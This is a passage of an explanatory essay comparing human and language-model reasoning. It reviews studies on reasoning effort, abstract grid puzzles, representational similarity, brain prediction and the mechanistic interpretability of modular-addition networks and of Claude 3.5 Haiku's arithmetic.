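Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that for DeepSeek-R1, one of the models, average time and average length had a correlation of 0.97 across the seven types, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it rests on seven points and almost anyone would find grid puzzles slower than sums. Within a type, the correlation averaged 0.57, so length accounts for about a third of the variation in how long people took on problems of the same type.

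Critics disputed what follows from this. Ivan Vankov and colleagues found that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote lengthy reasoning even for 2 + 2, and that turning its effort setting up or down hardly changed its accuracy on five of six tasks. They suspected that it had learned to be verbose in certain situations. Marin Dujmović objected to the inference itself, with a comparison between a bird and a car. (Both take longer over longer distances, which tells us nothing about wings or engines.)

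Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models on six of the tasks, using data from between 24 and 310 people per task. In every task, the length of the models' output correlated with the time people took, with coefficients from 0.24 to 0.91. Changing the effort setting barely affected this correlation, but it also had little effect on how much the models wrote, so the result is weaker evidence than it might have been. The results for arithmetic are more informative. People were reliably slower at sums that required carrying when the numbers appeared as digits, but not when they appeared as words. The larger model's token counts showed the same pattern, which a general tendency to write at length would not explain.

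An extra carry takes an extra step in almost any digit-by-digit method, so the match doesn't show that model and person carry in the same way. De Varda and colleagues accept something close to this in their replies to critics. They defend the match as one between the demands that problems place on a sensible solver, not between algorithms.

But imitating text does not seem to be enough to produce the match. Hu and Wang describe earlier experiments in which developers trained small models to copy the written reasoning of larger ones. The small models reproduced the style, but their average correlation with human time fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The larger models had learned how to allocate effort while training on correct outcomes. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that the match also holds when the task is to find the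 best explanation for some evidence, where the form of a problem gives no clue to its difficulty. Arthur also found that people and models tended to make similar errors.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Grid puzzles show a solver's concepts more directly, because the solver can state the rule it has found. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids show a transformation, such as removing the top and bottom objects, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC groups 480 such tasks by simple ideas like "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people solved 91% of them and GPT-4 solved 25%.

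By 2025 that gap had closed for puzzles in text form. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid 76% of the time when it could run computer code, compared with 73% for people on their first attempts. The researchers then prompted o3 and two other models for their rules, and sorted these by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fitted the examples, and wrong rules.

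About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The text versions of the puzzles use arbitrary numbers for colours. On the puzzle about top and bottom objects, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted every example but failed on the new grid. Another puzzle asked for the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 counted how often each number occurred, took the rarest numbers, and returned the second smallest of them, which was the right answer. The models' rules also mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's did, and objects and shapes less often.

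People saw pictures while the models read rows of digits, so these results don't show that the models lack the concept of an object. A person given only the digits might also look for patterns in them, though Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested this. They also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. When the models received images instead, o3's accuracy fell to 29%, but it stated the intended rule in 40% of the tasks, so it sometimes found the rule and still produced the wrong grid.

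A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the grid. The researchers checked whether the grids followed from the stated rules and found that they did in over 90% of the cases examined. This agreement does not show that the rule came before the grid.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,600 new puzzles to test models without relying on the models' statements. Each puzzle has ten test grids, so a rule that works by luck on one grid would probably fail on another. All the models tested had open weights, and the best got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Across puzzles, the models' activations grouped mainly by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, and much less by the benchmark's concepts, such as "inside and outside".

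That could be a difference from human concepts, but it could equally be a difference from the categories the benchmark's designers chose. Recolouring and moving are ordinary ideas, and we don't know which grouping people would prefer without asking them to sort the same puzzles.

### Common strings, long puzzles and easy questions

Some differences between people and language models come from how the models learn. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4's uneven letter counts come from the same paper.

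Decoding letter by letter doesn't require knowing how common the sentence is, so GPT-4 was evidently relying on something else. But people also find familiar words easier to read and may guess the end of a half-decoded sentence, and McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the ciphers. They later tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which did much better overall but was still more accurate on likely strings and used fewer tokens on them. Token counts used to measure a problem's difficulty may therefore partly reflect how likely the string is.

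The best-known dispute about such failures concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Simulators checked each move. The models' accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help much.

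The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on how the models reasoned. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that listing every move for the larger towers would exceed the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test had no solution. He found that models could write a short program that prints the moves for a tower too large to list. OpenAI says newer models no longer fail in this way. If so, the collapse was specific to particular models rather than common to language models in general.

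The models' failure on long puzzles was not strong evidence of a non-human process. The Apple team tested no people, and few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. The more interesting finding was that the models reduced their effort just as the puzzles became hard, but people also give up on problems that look hopeless.

A fairer test of how models differ from people would use questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google built one in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of its 544 questions correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when the researchers required correct answers on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The remaining gap therefore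 seems to come more from perception than from reasoning, and more from inconsistency than from inability. The inconsistency matters if being rational means responding to reasons, as in the case of the stamp collector's name.

### Comparing distances

A person's representations are hard to compare directly with a model's because neither comes with labels showing which parts correspond. The fifth number in a model's activations, for example, has no counterpart in someone's head, or even in another model. In representational similarity analysis, researchers avoid this problem by measuring how far apart every pair of items is in each system, then checking whether the two sets of distances agree.

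Suppose some people rate how different three animals are, on a scale from 0 to 10. Two models represent the same animals as pairs of numbers:

| | People | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Penguin | | (0, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Trout | | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| **Distance** robin–penguin | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Distance** penguin–trout | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **Distance** robin–trout | 8 | 5 | 5 |

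To correlate two columns of distances, we first subtract each column's average, which leaves −3, 0 and 3 for people and −1, 0 and 1 for Model 1. We then multiply the matching entries and add the products, which gives 3 + 0 + 3 = 6. Finally, we divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(18 × 2) = 6. The correlation is 1, so Model 1 arranges the animals exactly as people do, but on a different scale. For Model 2, subtracting the average leaves 0, −1 and 1, and the same calculation gives 3 / 6 = 0.5. Model 2 places the penguin closer to the trout than to the robin, perhaps because penguins and trout both swim.

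With three animals, this proves very little. If we shuffled Model 1's three distances at random, we would get a correlation of 1 in one case out of six and at least 0.5 in half of them. A hundred items give 4,950 pairs, which makes a chance match much less likely.

A high score means that two systems represent the same items as similar and the same items as different. It doesn't show how either system uses those representations. The shopper and the cash register could both represent 4 as closer to 5 than to 9 and still add in different ways.

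### Predicting brain activity during video games

Brain recordings let researchers compare what happens inside people and models without relying on what people report. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 32 adults learning unfamiliar video games. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in small regions of the brain. The players had to discover by trial and error which coloured squares on a grid to collect, push or avoid. Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds for each level.

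Eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families played the same games through text descriptions that gave the colour and position of each square. The number of steps they took to reach a first win was much closer to the human range than it was for conventional game-playing networks, which needed far more practice. But the models solved only between 11% and 65% of levels, while people solved 75%.

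The models also learned less from winning. People typically took 32 steps to win again, while the models took 45 to 88. Their written reasoning showed that the models took longer because they often repeated their first winning route exactly on the second attempt, even after describing a shorter one. The larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models almost never did.

The researchers used regression instead of similarity analysis for the brain comparison. They fed seven of the models the game states that each person had seen, and recorded the activations before the models wrote anything. They then fitted a weighted sum of these activations to each brain region's signal on part of the data, and tested the fit on the rest. Regression is more lenient than comparing distances, because it can give weight to the useful parts of the activations and ignore the others.

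In visual areas, the best models' predictions correlated with the recorded signal at about 0.07 to 0.10. The conventional game-playing networks stayed below 0.015, and an untrained copy of a language model did about as badly, so training on text had improved the models' predictions. Even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the signal. Much of the rest is scanner noise, but Botos and colleagues could not easily estimate how much, since no two people played exactly the same game.

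They attribute the match to how the models represented the current state of the game, not to planning. Giving the models hints about the rules didn't change the match, and neither did cutting the game's history to a tenth of its length. Their reading is sensible, because a person looking at the screen and a model reading a list of positions both have to keep track of where things are, and the match may reflect little more than that. A mid-sized Qwen model predicted brain activity best, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro played most like a person, so the two kinds of resemblance were strongest in different models.

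### Categories and compression

People class both robins and penguins as birds, but they consider robins more typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani and colleagues asked whether language models organise words in the same way. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had judged what belonged to each category and how typical it was. They then clustered the models' vectors for the same words.

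The clusters matched the human categories well above chance, but the distance between an item and the name of its category only weakly followed people's judgments of how typical the item was. The models seemed to class penguins as birds, for example, but to capture little of how unusual they are.

Shani and colleagues explain this by a trade-off. A good set of categories should be simple, but it should also group things that are alike. They scored each set with the formula

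L = I(X; C) + β × D

where I(X; C) is the amount of information that the category gives about the item, D is the average spread of the vectors within a category, and β sets the balance between the two. Eight items in two equal categories carry 1 bit of information, and in four equal categories 2 bits. The finer division costs more but should reduce the spread. A lower L means more efficient compression, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models favour statistical compactness, whereas people keep categories that are less compact but richer and more adaptable.

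The typicality result is the more convincing of the two. The clusters came from k-means, which searches for groups with a small spread, so they have an advantage on L, a score that rewards small spread. People never set out to minimise L. They use "bird" to make predictions, tell stories and decide what to put on a feeder. The comparison does suggest that people and models have different concepts, but the difference is in how finely they divide familiar things and for what purpose. People could still recognise the models' categories.

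### Do models converge on one representation?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that networks represent the world in more similar ways as they improve, even when some learn from images and others from text, because images and text record the same underlying world. If they are right, studying one network can tell us about others. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

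Huh and colleagues tested this with pairs of pictures and captions. For each pair, they listed the pictures that a vision model placed closest to the picture and the captions that a language model placed closest to the caption, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. The lists overlapped more for better language models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that is weak agreement or strong agreement partly hidden by noise.

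The three animals show how to compute such a score and why it needs a baseline. In both models, the penguin is the nearest neighbour of the robin and of the trout. The penguin's own nearest neighbour is the robin in Model 1 but the trout in Model 2. The nearest neighbours therefore match for two of the three animals, giving a score of 2/3. But each animal has only two possible neighbours, so random choices would match half the time, and 2/3 is only slightly better than chance.

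In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported that common similarity scores tend to rise with the width and depth of the networks, even when the representations are unrelated. Larger models could therefore seem to agree more partly because of their size. The researchers estimated the chance level for each comparison by shuffling the items, so that one network's "beach" might be matched with another's "violin", and corrected the scores accordingly.

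After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Representations still matched in which items are neighbours, even between vision and language models, but not in the exact distances between items. The paper proposes a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. For example, two models may both come to place beaches near harbours but differ in how far they place either from a violin.

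Even the weaker hypothesis is about how models resemble each other. If the neighbourhoods they share come from the world, there is some reason to expect models to resemble people too. But people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. Two networks trained on this material could agree because the world has that structure or because people describe it that way, and comparing more networks trained on human records won't show which explanation is right.

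## Small networks taken apart completely

Networks trained only on arithmetic, with no human writing, cannot have copied their methods from people. They are also small enough that researchers have worked out some of these methods almost completely.

The best-known case is addition modulo a number, where only the remainder counts. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. Its input was two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. The network trained on the right answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and eventually got almost all the others right too.

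### Adding with sines and cosines

The network had learned a version of the dial that adds 47 and 38 by turning a pointer. A network has no pointer, so it stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which give a point's position on a circle. It then combines the angles A and B of the two inputs with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

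To add 10 and 3 on a clock this way, put 12 at 0° and space the hours 30° apart. Then 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The formulas give

cos(A + B) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sin(A + B) = −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1.

The network still has to turn this point into an answer. It gives every candidate answer, at angle C, the score

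cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

which is highest when C matches A + B. The candidate 1 scores 0.866² + 0.5² = 1. Its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The formulas multiply a number that depends on the first input by one that depends on the second, whereas most of a transformer's operations are weighted sums. Attention can compute these products because it multiplies the information it takes from each position by a proportion that also depends on the inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the network's four attention components do roughly this and that the neurons complete the calculation.

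### Why one dial is not enough

On the clock, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.866. With 113 numbers on the dial, the neighbours score 0.998. To make the right answer even a hundred times as probable as either of them, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000. That would take large weights, which were discouraged in training by weight decay, a technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

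A second dial, with the numbers in a different order, solves this problem more cheaply. Suppose successive hours on the second dial are 150° apart. Then 10 is at 60°, 3 is at 90°, and their sum, 150°, is again the position of 1. But 12 and 2 are now far from 1, and adding the two scores removes them from contention:

| Candidate answers to 10 + 3 | Score, hours 30° apart | Score, hours 150° apart | Total |
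|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 and 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 and 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over its closest rival grows from 0.13 to 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five dials, each with 113 marks, on which consecutive numbers were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks apart. These spacings are called frequencies because each is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle. An answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is too high by 16 scores well at both of these frequencies but scores −0.65 at frequency 52. All five scores peak together only at the right answer.

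### Removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network used these waves by intervening on its neurons' activations. Ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, seemed to carry the result. The loss on new pairs was originally 0.00000024, which means the network was almost certain of the right answers. When the researchers removed the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they kept only those directions, the loss fell to half its original value, so the rest of the activity was slightly harmful noise.

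The same analysis explained what researchers call grokking, a delayed and sudden improvement on new examples. Early in training, the network resembled the stored table of sums, getting all its training pairs right but failing on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions of the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well they did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, accuracy on new pairs hardly changed, but the network came to rely more and more on the waves. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. So the method had formed gradually, well before it improved accuracy on new pairs. These measures do not forecast the jump, because they use frequencies found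 in the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot tell in advance when the jump will come.

Other runs of the same experiment settled on different frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced such choices to chance in a simpler network with 512 neurons that added modulo 23. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and the frequency with the best start outgrows the rest. A single neuron gives only a noisy indication of the answer, but the neurons that share a frequency have their waves shifted by evenly spread amounts, so their errors largely cancel, as in a vote.

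### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can learn more than one method for this task. They trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other gave both inputs the same fixed weight, so its attention could not multiply them together. Both learned to add, and both arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary one used the method described above, which they call the clock, and that the other used a method they call the pizza.

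The pizza method takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoints between 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all lie on a line through the centre at 15°, half the angle of the answer. Pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on a line at 30°. So the network can get the answer by finding which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint. Averaging two points needs no multiplication, and the remaining steps need only absolute values. Two neurons can produce an absolute value together if one passes on x when it is positive and the other passes on −x when that is positive.

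This method has a weakness that the clock method doesn't. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The signal is scaled by |cos((A − B)/2)|, which shrinks as the two inputs get closer to being opposite. For 12 and 1 this factor is 0.97, and for 10 and 3 it is 0.26. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. More circles help because pairs that are almost opposite on one can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention network only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. The other network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

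A network's mistakes and scores both help to show which of the two methods it uses. In the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula for about 75%.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute how much the two kinds of network differ. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they compared hundreds of trained networks and found the two kinds almost indistinguishable in their first layer of neurons. Nearly all these neurons add a wave in one input to a wave in the other, which produces the pizza's midpoints. They even found this pattern in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues were wrong about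 where the multiplication happens, but their account of the circles, the small set of frequencies and the final scores still holds.

Largely the same team had already proposed a common scheme in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. If the answer on a clock leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, it must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. If it also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, it must be 1, 5 or 9, so the answer is 1, the only number on both lists.

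Such neat lists aren't possible modulo a prime like 59 or 113, but the networks do something similar. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its dial, and the groups from several dials overlap at the answer. When exact groups were available, as they are modulo 66, the networks tended to use them.

The scheme also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues' formula shows that seven frequencies picked at random are enough for addition modulo 113, meaning that the right answer has at least an even chance of beating every other answer by a quarter of its own score. For addition modulo a million, 19 are enough. The number of frequencies they found in trained networks grew with the modulus at the same logarithmic rate. They could not explain why some simpler networks use every available frequency, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

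The clock and the pizza can count as one algorithm or two, depending on how much detail the definition of an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a road network in the same order but store their lists of places in different formats. If differences of this kind are ignored, their case for a single method is good. But the differences matter for predicting mistakes, because only the pizza works poorly on opposite numbers.

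The waves also appear beyond these transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Assign and Add* (2026) found a neuron that almost perfectly matched a theoretical prediction, in a network that had to work out the values of variables before adding them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to multiplication, which becomes addition when each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm.

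### Two readings of the same shuffles

Clock arithmetic is a simple example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group. The task is to take two shuffles and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) interpret networks trained on this task as multiplying matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers that can stand for an operation such as a rotation, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing both operations in turn. (Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation, a different sense of the word from a network's internal state.) On this interpretation, the network converts the two shuffles a and b to matrices and multiplies them. To test each candidate c,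 it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. With the simplest matrices for five cards, this total is the number of cards that end up where they started, which is 5 if c is right and at most 3 if c is wrong.

Among other evidence, Chughtai and colleagues could recover the entries of the product matrix from the neurons' activations with tiny errors. When they removed the main component that carried this product, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55. Addition on a dial is a special case of the method, since a rotation can be written as a matrix.

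Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They could not find the matrices in the weights, apart from a trivial one that records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. They argue instead that the neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5.

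For example, suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 1 to place m, and the second moves the card in place n to place 5. Together they move the card from place 1 to place 5 only if m = n. A neuron can test this by giving the five possible values of n the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, giving the values of m the same numbers with the signs reversed, and adding the two. The total is zero exactly when m and n match. If the neuron is active, the card did not go to place 5, which rules out a fifth of the possible answers. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of starting and final place, identify the combined shuffle.

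A neuron that stays at zero for negative totals misses about half the mismatches, so other neurons must detect them. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that a network would do better if its neurons responded to the size of the total regardless of its sign. They made this change in 128 networks, and the average loss fell from two millionths to less than a trillionth. The matrix reading gives no reason to expect this improvement. They also explain how sorting into cosets could produce the patterns that led the first team to the matrix reading.

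The choice between these readings affects how alien the method looks. A person combining two shuffles would probably follow each card from place to place, which is close to the coset tests, whereas few people would think of multiplying matrices. However, the networks also used some cosets that have nothing to do with following one card. The researchers disagreed about what kind of method the networks used, even though they agreed on the task and the design and could inspect every weight.

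### Testing an explanation by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both earlier teams had found real properties of individual neurons but had not shown how the neurons work together. Their explanation combines the two teams' findings. The networks do use matrices, but they apply them to a small set of arrows that the matrices only rearrange. For three cards, these could be three arrows in a plane, 120° apart. For five cards, there are five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions. A neuron's response depends on where the matrix sends one of these arrows, so it is the same for all the shuffles in a coset.

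To test this, they asked how much each explanation lets someone prove about a network's accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation should provide a guarantee about accuracy with less work.

Their method builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the next highest. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network and the differences could reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the real network may still be right, but the explanation does not prove it. The share of pairs that pass this test is a proven minimum for the real network's accuracy.

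Wu and colleagues applied the test to 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles:

| Basis of the proof | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| Arrows exchanged by matrices | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average for the arrows combines a guarantee of close to 100% accuracy for about half the networks with no guarantee for most of the others. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found gaps in their own understanding, because many of those networks departed from the explanation in specific ways, for instance by lacking some of the neurons it calls for. They also report no useful guarantee from the matrix reading, which doesn't explain how the neurons multiply the matrices.

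A score of 0% does not refute the coset reading, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues say theirs may have been too pessimistic. But when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset reading could not fit, the results still favored that reading. Passing those interventions was therefore weaker support than it seemed, although they could have exposed a wrong explanation. A tight proof is stronger support because it accounts for everything in the network that could have changed the answer, though two different explanations might both yield good proofs.

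### From 227,000 weights to a trillion

The addition networks are a clear case of reasoning that is both non-human and rational. Nobody taught them trigonometry, and hardly anyone adds by comparing waves, but the method works for a reason that anyone who knows the formulas can check. Its output also changes correctly with the input. In the clock example, changing 3 to 4 moves the highest score from 1 to 2.

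These networks differ from people much more clearly in how they compute than in the concepts they use. Angles, matrices and cosets are all in textbooks, although Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of the matrix algorithm they proposed. The familiarity of these concepts is weak evidence about what networks learn in general, because researchers chose the tasks partly for their well-understood mathematics. They recognised the waves because they already knew how to look for them. A network that relied on an unfamiliar concept would have been harder to explain, and the attempt might have failed.

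Size is the most obvious obstacle to applying this work to language models. Nanda and colleagues' network has about 227,000 weights, so a model with a trillion is more than four million times larger. They had to do much of the analysis by hand, and they note that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

The tasks may be a greater obstacle. Each small network performed one task, and researchers could list every possible input along with the right answer. Wu and colleagues' proofs depend on such a list. No one can list everything a person might ask a language model, and many questions have no formula for the right answer. A language model also learns arithmetic with the same weights it uses for everything else in its training text, so it won't necessarily learn the same method as a network trained only to add.

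## Tracing computations inside large models

Researchers cannot analyze a large language model as completely as those small networks, but they can trace part of its computation on a single prompt. The best-known method comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

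### Drawing an attribution graph

The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model chose its next token. It first replaces the feed-forward blocks, whose neurons often respond to several unrelated things, with a transcoder, which is easier to interpret. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from its input instead of reproducing a vector of activations, so its features represent steps in a computation. In Anthropic's version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's block and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

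The researchers then run the model on one prompt and record the active features. They hold the attention proportions at the values the original model computed. They also add the transcoder's errors back as "error nodes", so that the substitute's output matches the original's exactly on this prompt. With attention fixed, one feature's effect on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If two features with activations 2 and 3 connect to a third with weights 0.5 and −0.2, they contribute 1 and −0.6, which add up to 0.4. The third feature becomes active if its total input is high enough.

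Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between nodes. A pruning program keeps the nodes that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. It typically discards nine out of ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group similar ones by hand. For example, three features for different spellings of "digital" become a single box.

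The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress one group of features in the original model or add another, then check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### What the substitute leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues also ran the substitute without error nodes or fixed attention, in a small research model with 18 layers. Its most likely next token matched the original's on half the test prompts. This was a demanding test, because they had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. Haiku's transcoder had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. Error nodes make up the difference but don't explain how the model computed it. Haiku refused a malware request disguised by odd spelling and capitals, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes,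 so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

Holding attention fixed creates another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(b)" but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's site for this research, lists a July 2025 method for adding explanations of attention to the graphs.

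The substitute may also reach the same result by different steps. In one prompt, the model had to match Copenhagen with its country, by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. When Ameisen and colleagues gave each layer its own transcoder, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features in a row. Their usual transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but can hide steps that the original model takes. Changing a feature had similar effects on the next layer in both models, but the effects diverged over later layers.

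Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published a selection of the successes. This matters for judging how alien the models are, because a graph becomes readable when people can label its features, so the method probably succeeds more often on computations that people find familiar. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), who propose a competition on mathematical reasoning in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, complain more generally that compelling case studies dominate the field and are hard to compare. Case studies can still show that a mechanism exists, and other groups can now check them on open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, describes several reimplementations of the method for these models.

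### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly in a single pass, without writing any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths in the graph. The first estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and 59 feeding a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds another for sums near 92. The second finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feeding a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds another for sums ending in 5.

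Neither path is enough alone, since many numbers are near 92 and many end in 5. Each path raises the scores of the answers that fit its result, and 95 fits both. After 95, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85, which is seven away from the estimate, so the estimate can be off by several units without changing the answer. The method also doesn't need a separate carry step, because the first path estimates the sum of the full numbers, which already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

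Interventions in the original model largely confirmed this. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the path for the last digit weakened, but the path for size stayed mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

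They also explain why the model needs something like the one-digit addition table that children memorise. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is positive. Suppose a feature's total for two numbers is p(first) + q(second), and that it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then both brackets on the left are positive:

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

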